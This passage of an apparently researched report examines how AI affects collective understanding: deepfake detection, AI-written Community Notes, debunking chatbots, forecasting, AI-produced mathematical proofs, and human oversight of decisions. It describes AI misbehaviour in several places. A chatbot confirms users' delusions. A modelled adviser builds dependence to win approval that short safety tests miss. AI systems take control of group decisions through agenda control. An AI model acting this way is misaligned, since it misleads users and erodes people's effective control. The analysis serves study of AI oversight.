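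Warnings about fakes may also weaken genuine evidence. If they make people overestimate how common fakes are, people will trust genuine recordings less than they should. In *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*, a general warning reduced people's trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article, while debunking the article's specific claims did.

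Trusted sources may be the best defence against both problems. Viewers can give a video from an unknown account a weight of 9 and still give one from a careful newspaper a weight of 900, provided the newspaper very rarely publishes a fake. People relied on witnesses and institutions in the same way before photography. But this defence depends on the newspaper's verification desk keeping up and on the public agreeing about which newspapers are careful.

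### Detection and labels

People are poor at spotting deepfakes unaided. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the fake from five videos, when guessing would have given 20%. Training helps somewhat. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compares five short lessons, which improved people's ability to tell real images from fake ones by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. But as generators improve, the flaws that such lessons teach people to look for may disappear.

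Software does better, but not well enough to make video strong evidence again. The Canadian detector correctly classed 99.2% of real images and 77.9% of fakes. Suppose a video detector were equally accurate in the mayor example, with fakes surfacing for 10% of honest mayors. If a mayor's video passed, the probability of guilt would rise from 8% to only 29%. Getting back to 90% would take a detector that caught about 99% of fakes. And if forgers can run the detector themselves and publish only the fakes that pass, a pass is almost no evidence that a video is real.

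False alarms also help liars, because a politician caught in a genuine photograph could cite the detector as proof that it was fake. At those error rates, about one in eight of the images flagged in Canada was probably real.

Labels on AI content are weak for a different reason, which is that they depend on the people who make the fakes. By June 2026 more than 30 US states had laws on AI-generated media that apply to political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most require a disclaimer, and some ban certain deepfakes. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall link between such laws and how much AI content candidates produced. This is a limited test because most of the laws cover only deceptive content, so a campaign can obey them and still use plenty of AI.

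Even partial labelling helps a little, because it leaves fewer fakes among the unlabelled videos. If makers labelled 27% of the fake mayor videos, as in the October count of ads, the chance that the mayor is guilty given an unlabelled video would be 11% instead of 8%. But the forgers who most want to deceive are the least likely to label their fakes.

Labeling what is real may work better. Talarico ended his own ads with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.", but anyone can copy that line. A much harder label to forge is a digital signature, which a camera can compute from each recording using a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that the file has not changed since. If forgers could almost never obtain a valid signature, a signed video could again be about as strong as evidence as any video was when fakes were rare.

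A signature shows which device made a recording, but not whether the scene was staged or the camera was pointed at a screen. While few cameras sign their recordings, most genuine videos will be unsigned, and fakes will still weaken them as evidence. Once nearly all cameras sign theirs, an unsigned video becomes suspicious in itself. If 95% of genuine videos of bribery were signed, and unsigned fakes still surfaced for 10% of honest mayors, an unsigned video should lower the probability of guilt from 1% to about 0.5%. That would hurt a witness who has only an old phone, or who has removed the signature so that the mayor can't trace the video to her.

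## Evidence that AI can improve collective understanding

Fakes overload editors and courts because making a claim now takes much less work than checking one. But AI can also reduce the work of checking by finding evidence, explaining it to doubters and testing proofs line by line, which strengthens the balancing loops that catch errors. This is the best argument against the idea that AI will erode collective understanding, and parts of the argument now have good experimental support.

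### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can answer the specific reasons a person gives for believing a conspiracy theory, even when most of their friends can't. Someone who believes that NASA faked the moon landings might point out that the flag seems to wave without any wind. A chatbot can explain why, and it can answer the person's next ten reasons as well. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with GPT-4. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

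To find out why, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 American adults, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In one, average belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who chatted with the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Among those who had leaned towards believing, 23% ended up leaning against, compared with 1.5% of the comparison group. The other experiment changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

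| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| People know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the facts was the only change that made a clear difference. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so tone and framing may still matter a little. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust changed their minds substantially.

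These results show that people respond to evidence even on beliefs they hold strongly, which is encouraging. They are less reassuring about AI, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuade about as well as accurate ones. The conversations corrected beliefs because the researchers told a mostly truthful model to argue against conspiracy theories. A chatbot that tries to please its user can reinforce false beliefs instead, as Claude did when it confirmed people's delusions.

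### AI-written notes on X

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, people outside the company have also been able to run AI systems that propose notes, but only people can rate the notes.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the daily number of notes rated helpful rose by 86% in the following year. SpaceXAI's own AI writer produced 52% of the helpful notes in June 2026 while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. For 42% of the posts with a helpful note, no person had proposed a note. Some of those posts would otherwise have had no note, but on others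 a volunteer may have held back because the AI had already written one.

The speed of notes matters as much as their volume. Miller and colleagues cite research by Slaughter and colleagues in which reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared. If each share of a false post leads to another 0.9 on average, 100 initial shares become 1,000. A note present from the start would reduce the 0.9 to about 0.49 and the total to about 195. A note that arrives after 800 shares can prevent at most 200. When the company's AI and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the AI was first 60% of the time.

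In a test from outside the company, Li and Bakker (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 100, centrist and left-leaning volunteers rated the AI's notes about 10 points higher than the human ones, while right-leaning volunteers rated them only about 1 point higher. A smaller share of the AI's notes reached the public (13%, compared with 18% of the human notes), at least partly because X made AI writers wait until users had flagged a post, so their notes appeared later and collected fewer ratings.

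Neither study checked whether the AI's notes were true. SpaceXAI trains one of its writing models on what volunteers have found helpful, which carries some of the same risk as training a chatbot on its users' approval. Flattering people who disagree with each other is harder than flattering one person, but both sides could still find a note helpful if it repeats a mistake they share.

AI-written notes also still need volunteers to rate them. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it to everyone, and 54% of the undecided notes had fewer. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a type of note X has since added, which an AI drafts and volunteers improve through ratings and suggestions. These notes take even more of the same volunteers' time.

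### Helping groups find common ground

Tessler and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in 2024. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticise the most promising statement, and the system revises it.

People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, modestly above the 50% that would mean a tie. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups also ended up less divided and that the results held up in a representative sample of the British public. The main attraction is that software could mediate for thousands of groups at once.

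A less divided group isn't necessarily better informed, since the crew at Mann Gulch largely agreed too. The mediator should help with this by collecting everyone's opinion before they influence one another. After reading the criticisms, it also gave minority views more than their proportional weight, which may be unfair to the majority but could be useful when the minority knows something the others don't. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a deeper objection from Volpe, who argues that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus, and that a system designed to produce consensus may undermine real deliberation.

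Participants still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this time commitment as the main limit on such systems and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people nearly all that time, but they would no longer hear each other's reasons.

### Forecasting

Forecasts are easier to judge than notes or group statements because they can be checked against what happens. AI forecasters have improved quickly, mainly because they can do so much research. A human forecaster who works with an AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

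The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus tournament with hundreds of entrants, AI systems came first, second and fifth in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

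A third comparison is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus results still make rough parity believable, because they use current human forecasts.

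AI can match skilled forecasters, but Dominus (2026) found that no ForecastBench entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten the prediction-market prices it was given, which combine many people's judgments. Still, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that combining AI forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the AI did add some information.

AI forecasts may help most with questions that have no prediction market, such as how many cases of fever a district hospital will see next month. But a health ministry deciding whether to close an abattoir needs to know how many cases there would be with and without the closure. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago, and that experts think they still trail the best humans. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check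 against events, because if the ministry closes the abattoir, nobody will see what would have happened had it stayed open.

### Mathematics as the hard test

Mathematics has the most rigorous checking of any field, and AI has recently changed it more than almost any other. If better checking were enough for collective understanding, mathematicians should welcome these changes.

A proof assistant such as Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Turing Agent* (2026) explains that a small trusted program called the kernel certifies each proof. The kernel is not an AI, and readers who trust it can accept a result without trusting the proof's author.

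Formal proof checking has corrected published mathematics before. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, but the referees could not fully check it. His Flyspeck project completed a formal proof in 2014 and found errors in the published proof, most of them minor. That work took people more than a decade, and systems such as *Turing Agent* now use AI agents to turn ordinary proofs into formal ones.

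People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that the computer can't rule out a mistranslation. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can mean something unexpected. But reading a page of definitions is much less work than reading hundreds of pages of proof.

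On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, thousands of AI agents took 88 hours. Three days later Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that a solution used to be a sign of something more valuable, new understanding, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying, teaching and connecting to other ideas. Companies that mass-produce solutions may not produce that understanding.

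Tao had described the mechanism a month earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). For a result to be useful, someone has to prove, check and explain it, and other mathematicians have to absorb it into their work and eventually into textbooks. AI greatly speeds up the proving and checking, so proofs pile up waiting to be explained and absorbed. An online collection of problems posed by Paul Erdős already has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for. Tao also notes that AI models learned mathematics from the textbooks this process produces. If people stopped digesting proofs, later models might have less to learn from.

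Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages, was already too much for any one mathematician to fully absorb, and understanding what AI produces may likewise take many people.

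### Knowing more while understanding less

A society can know more while its members understand less. Most people who take antibiotics know the drugs work but couldn't explain how. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between getting a belief from a reliable source and understanding the reasons for it. He worries that reliable AI will weaken the incentive to learn, as in the knowledge-collapse model, and leave professionals and citizens worse at judging claims.

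Whether relying on computer-checked proofs damages sense-making depends on which mistakes people can still catch. Suppose an engineer designs a pipe for a compressible gas using a computer-checked theorem about incompressible fluids. Her design is wrong even though the theorem is true. The proof checker can't detect this error because it verifies only the proof, so someone has to understand the theorem well enough to notice that it doesn't apply to the gas.

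A society can make excellent use of theorems that most people never read if a few thousand people understand fluids and others listen to them. By this test, mathematics has improved in one respect, because it catches false proofs better, and plenty of people still understand the subject. The medallists' concern is more serious for the next generation. Students gain understanding largely by working on problems, including ones they fail to solve. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls learning a lot at about 11 from a failed attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. A child can still do that even though the theorem has since been proved, but a doctoral student may find it harder to build a career on a problem that a machine could solve overnight.

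AI could also make understanding easier to acquire. The conspiracy experiments suggest that a model can find the explanation a particular person needs, which could also help a student stuck on one step of a proof. Tao finds that current models explain trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly, though he expects this to improve. He also warns against proofs that read too smoothly, because signs of the author's struggle show readers where to slow down.

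### Who checks the checker

When one AI checks another, both may have the same blind spots. Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of errors. If a second AI also misses 10%, and its misses are unrelated to the first's, only 1% of errors would get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they learned from the same pages, 5.5% would get past both. A person who misses 30% of errors would be a better second checker than this second AI if the person's misses were unrelated to the first AI's, since only 3% would get past both.

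Using different AI systems helps only if they fail in different ways. The *Hindustan Times* reports that the best forecasting systems combine models from several companies and have them debate. Adding more systems isn't enough. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse against the professionals than the best ten did, although this may be because many of the bots were weak.

The surest safeguard is to check AI output against something other than a language model. Lean's kernel can verify proofs, and forecasts can be compared with what happens. Context notes have no equivalent test, so they depend on human raters. SpaceXAI uses versions of its own model, Grok, both to write the notes and to predict which ones volunteers will find helpful, so the volunteers may be the first to assess a note independently of Grok.

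Concentration of control is a separate problem, because even an accurate checker gives power to whoever runs it. Anyone may build an AI writer for X, but of the 65 accounts that had started the admission process, only 19 were still active in June 2026, and one company's writer produced more than half of all helpful notes. Openness partly addresses this problem. X publishes its rating data and the algorithm that selects notes, and SpaceXAI has released its writer's code and prompts. This openness allowed Li and Bakker to run a rival writer and measure how people of different politics rated it. An outsider who found a bias in the system could demonstrate it publicly, but only X could change which posts it offers to AI writers.

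## What it means for humans to control a decision

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that it only makes sense to speak of control by a particular person or group, at a particular level. For example, a health minister may control the ministry's budget but not how each ward spends its share. The volunteers who rate notes on X control which ones the public sees, but the company limits their choice by deciding which posts AI systems may write notes about.

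Human control of a single decision means effective control, the ability to change the outcome in practice. Laws and company policies on AI often describe a person's position relative to the machine instead.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human in the loop has to approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop can watch and intervene, but the system carries on without them. A human out of the loop does neither. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. An influential scale of automation treats the first two roles as neighbouring levels. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. But if the person doesn't respond, the computer takes no action at level 5 and carries out every action at level 6.

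One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver before changing lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene. Even with emergency braking, the driver may be able to adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

These labels describe a person's position in the process but not their influence over the decision. Suppose two officials in a benefits office must each approve an AI system's decisions. One reads the files and rejects the decisions she thinks are wrong, while her colleague approves everything. Both are in the loop, but if the system started making different decisions, the colleague would approve those too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that approval given as a matter of routine provides no oversight. An official who is only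 on the loop, but watches closely and steps in when something looks odd, has more influence than the one who approves everything.

Influence also depends on where people get their information. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, an AI system flags possible tumours on a breast scan, and a radiologist examines the image and considers the patient's history, so she has her own grounds for disagreeing with the system. In another, a surgeon sees a patient's internal organs through a computer-generated overlay. He may have the same authority as the radiologist, but he has much less information to rely on if the overlay is wrong.

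### The humanwashing criticism

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "the loop" is a misleading metaphor that makes AI systems sound safer than they are. The metaphor suits remotely operated robots, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the motors' movements change what the sensors detect. An operator who joins this circuit is in an actual loop. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path, because its information comes from many places and its decisions do not routinely go back to them. In everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" means being told what is going on, so the phrase can make someone who is only informed sound in charge.

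Some decisions do produce feedback, as when a health ministry learns from new case counts whether its measures worked. But an official who approves loan refusals may never find out what happened to the people she refused. If so, the criticism applies to her, because she is one step in a one-way process.

The phrase "human in the loop" also has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an attack, and to machine learning, where the human's feedback trains the system. A company that pays people to label data could truthfully say it has humans in the loop, while its customers imagine someone more like a pilot.

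Companies can also have legal reasons to claim that a human is involved in a decision. EU data-protection law gives people certain rights only over decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a person to the process may remove those rights. The EU's highest court has narrowed this loophole by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Ben Green, a scholar cited by Wilson and colleagues, argues that requiring human oversight lets government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid blame for the harm.

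India's ration shops use Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to check who is entitled to subsidised food, and some people have been turned away when the check failed. A shopkeeper was present each time, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal.

Official guidance has sometimes encouraged the confusion. The European Commission's ethics guidelines list human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop approaches among the ways to ensure proper oversight. The EU's later AI Act requires more, including that overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgment.

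### Authority without control

Formal authority is the right to make or overturn a decision. Someone also has effective control if the outcome would be different had they reached a different view. The British monarch is in the loop for every bill, since none becomes law without royal assent, but no monarch has refused assent since 1708. The monarch kept formal authority but lost effective control, without any machines being involved. Few people regret this, because control passed to an elected parliament. Whether displacement is harmful therefore depends partly on who or what gains control.

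Control also depends on whether people can take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A patient under anaesthetic has almost no influence over the operation but will regain it in a few hours.

People can also lose control of a decision while keeping the legal right to take it back, and this is easier to miss. Suppose a city lets an AI system run its water supply but keeps engineers who practise running it by hand. The city can withdraw the delegation whenever it likes. If it later dismisses the engineers, it still has the right to switch the system off, but doing so would leave homes without water. In practice the city can no longer withdraw the delegation, even though neither the system nor the city's legal powers have changed.

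### Decisive coalitions

Groups make many important decisions, and each member's control depends on the others. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose measuring a group's control by its decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members' agreement is enough to settle a choice, and minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. Their three metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

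Suppose a five-member council decides by majority vote where to build a clinic. Any three members can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three people out of five.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which AI can reduce human control. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. The council could go down any of them:

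| Council | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All-human coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five humans | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Two humans leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI systems take two of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Five humans vote on two options an AI picked from ten | 10 | 3 | 10 |

When AI systems take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal winning coalitions of three members each, but only one is all-human. The three people must all agree to win without an AI's vote, while the two AIs voting together can win with the vote of any one person.

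How much this matters depends on how the AIs vote. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) explains that standard indices of voting power give the probability that a voter is decisive. If all five members vote independently and at random, each member, human or AI, has a 37.5% chance of deciding the result. If the two AIs are copies of one model and always vote together, each person's chance falls to 25%, while the pair has a 75% chance. Counting coalitions alone does not distinguish these two councils.

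Agenda control does not interfere with the council's voting. Suppose all five members rank the ten possible sites in the same order. An AI system that picks two sites for them to vote on can get any site chosen except the one they rank last, by pairing it with a site they like less. For example, the ninth-ranked site would beat the tenth by five votes to none. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* treats power as the menu of outcomes a person can choose from. By this measure, the council has two outcomes to choose from, while the AI has nine despite having no vote.

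The table shows no loss of control in this case because it covers only the vote that took place. Ten sites make 45 possible pairs, and the council could choose between the sites in only one pair. To include the other 44, an auditor would have to know that the other sites existed. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle route, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded. However, somebody has always had to draw up shortlists, and a council that can see the full list and add to it keeps most of its control.

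Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Even if everyone outside it agreed on something, they could not bring it about. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might never escape this state: the AIs in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly.

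Having only one minimal coalition does not show that AI has taken over, though. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, the whole jury, and an absolute monarchy has only one, the monarch. The terminal state means that humans have lost control only if the coalition contains few or no humans, or if its human members have no real say. Membership of the minimal coalitions is therefore the most informative of the three metrics, and Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions.

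### Voters who copy the machine

Counting the seats held by humans can overstate human control, because the people in them may copy an AI's recommendation. If three members of a five-member council always do so, the AI decides every majority vote, even though all ten possible three-member majorities consist entirely of humans.

Even occasional copying has a large effect. Suppose each member independently copies the AI in half of all votes and is otherwise equally likely to vote either way. The council's decision will then match the AI's recommendation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody copied it.

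Members who vote for an AI's recommendation may have their own reasons to support a good proposal, so agreement doesn't prove that they are copying the AI. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, but a falling rate could mean that the recommendations have improved. A better test would be to vary the recommendation at random and see whether the votes change with it.

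The model also includes only the people who make a decision, not those who carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions need them. For example, builders who refuse to work on an unsafe site can stop the clinic from being built without belonging to any decisive coalition. If machines did the building, the builders would lose that influence, even though the council's coalitions would not change.

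### Control lost through advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models copying by one person. In each round, the person does what an AI adviser recommends with probability *ε* and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to

*ε*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*ε*(*t*) + *η*(1 − *ε*(*t*))

where *η* is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and *δ* is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman's example, much like satellite navigation, is a driver who stops checking directions because they are usually right.

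The index of lost control compares what people could have achieved alone at the start with what they can achieve now, judged by their original goals. It has three parts:

control lost = lasting changes + lost guarantee − credit for good advice

Suppose a shopkeeper makes one decision a day, which is worth 1 if he decides alone and 0 if he follows bad advice. If he follows advice 30% of the time, he can guarantee himself an average of only 0.7 a day, whatever the adviser says, so his lost guarantee is 0.3. If the adviser always recommends what he would have done anyway, he still gets 1 a day. The credit for good advice is then also 0.3, and the index is zero. But Oberman points out that a kind adviser does not restore the guarantee, so the shopkeeper would have no protection if the adviser changed.

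Lasting changes are changes that people can't undo by ignoring the adviser from now on. If the shopkeeper sold his shop on bad advice, he won't get it back by making his own decisions tomorrow. So lasting changes can still accumulate under a cap on reliance, even though the cap limits the lost guarantee.

These results rest on several assumptions. The adviser can recommend anything the person could do alone, including carrying on as before. The person either follows the advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a different plan, as a driver might who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. The person's goals and unaided skill stay fixed, and how much they rely on the adviser does not depend on the quality of the advice. Real people think about advice and often stop following an adviser who misleads them, so the model may overstate their loss.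 But it also leaves out the loss that occurs when skills fade with disuse.

The model also shows when an adviser seeking approval would try to make people dependent. Suppose that the first message designed to build reliance lowers immediate approval by 0.1 but raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, because reliant users give higher ratings. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. The later gains add up to 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in one of 16, so the message increases total approval only in the longer session. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the difficulty for safety testers is real. They may see no such behaviour in short conversations and then release a system that remembers its users for years.

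### Four test cases

A judge whose clerk drafts her rulings is in the loop, because no ruling takes effect until she signs it. She also makes up the only minimal coalition by herself, whether or not she has a clerk. Whether she has effective control depends on what she knows besides the draft. If she has heard the case and read both sides' arguments, she can reject a bad draft. If she reads only the draft, the clerk has agenda control, because she may never learn of the precedents he left out. An AI clerk raises the same problem on a larger scale, since one system could draft for thousands of judges, including those who hear the appeals.

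A pilot who switches on the autopilot is on the loop, meaning that she no longer controls each small movement of the aircraft but still chooses where it goes and can take over. Some fighter jets are so unstable by design that nobody could fly them without a computer, so their pilots can't take back that low-level control in flight. Yet these pilots still control where they go, and they can manoeuvre better than in a more stable aircraft. Giving up control at a low level, even irreversibly, can increase control at a higher one, as long as the machine keeps responding to the pilot.

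An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, so its investors give up choosing companies. They can sell on any working day, so they can easily withdraw this delegation. But the fund's manager usually casts the votes that come with the shares. Even without AI, then, investors keep effective control of their own money while dropping out of the coalitions that decide how companies are run. The right to withdraw also works better for one investor than for all of them, because share prices would fall sharply if everybody sold at once.

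An adviser who is always right is the hardest case. Someone who follows the advice gets better results than she would alone, and she can still refuse it. By the test of effective control, she has lost nothing if she would notice a reason to refuse and could manage without the advice. But her alternatives may shrink over time. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) describes simulations in which an AI nudged people towards whichever action it calculated to be best for them, which could leave them with far fewer options.

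Some choices also have no correct answer for an adviser to give. An adviser might tell the council exactly how long each village's journey to the clinic would be, but the council would still have to decide whether to shorten the average journey or the longest one. If the council lets the adviser decide that too, it is no longer setting its own goals.

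## Why human review often fails to give control

Even radiologists, who can examine a breast scan for themselves, often accept an AI system's wrong reading of it in experiments.

Many laws and company policies rely on human reviewers to catch AI's mistakes. But reviewers may trust the system too much, have too little time, lose their skills from lack of practice, or be unable to follow what the system did. They then still take part in the decision but have no effective control over the result.

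### Automation bias

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists for automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

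| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Press summaries sometimes confuse the groups. RBC-Ukraine, for example, wrongly attributes the figure of under 20% to experienced specialists.

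*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these numbers to hospitals, because the researchers presented made-up suggestions as an AI system's and made many of them wrong. A real system that made fewer mistakes would mislead radiologists less often, but they might trust it more. The experiment also included no readings without suggestions, so it can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

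A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), does include that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in brain arteries, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the exact figures are uncertain.

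Radiologists may find it harder to resist the AI's error when it misses something than when it raises a false alarm, because only a false alarm gives them a specific spot to examine and dismiss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was none. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and more briefly.

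The bias also appears outside medicine. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People using a calculator, by contrast, hand over one step and still judge the result. In three experiments at the Wharton business school and online, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

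Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half the puzzles and, when they did, followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it, although about half its answers were wrong.

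The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because most people got these puzzles wrong without help, and many would have chosen the same tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14 points across all puzzles, including the 47% on which people never opened the chat. If it had no effect on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the ones where people consulted it.

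Surrender can still make people more accurate overall. The chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong, so people would do better with it as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But someone whose job is to catch the chatbot's mistakes could get more answers right with its help and still fail at that job.

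### Too little time

An official who reviews 60 decisions in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If an AI system raises the number to 600, she has 48 seconds. The Straits Times column describes the same problem in war, where AI can find many more targets and cut the time between finding and attacking one from hours to minutes or even seconds. A commander may still make the final decision on each target but have little time to question it.

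Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. When people worked without the chatbot, the limit lowered their accuracy from 47% to 33%. When the chatbot was wrong, people followed it about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%). But under the limit, people who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one in time. Only about 6% of consultations in which the chatbot was wrong ended with a correct answer.

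When the chatbot's answers were correct, people who regularly used it still got 71% right under the time limit. So a hurried reviewer has good reason to rely on the system, even though she is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### Skills that fade

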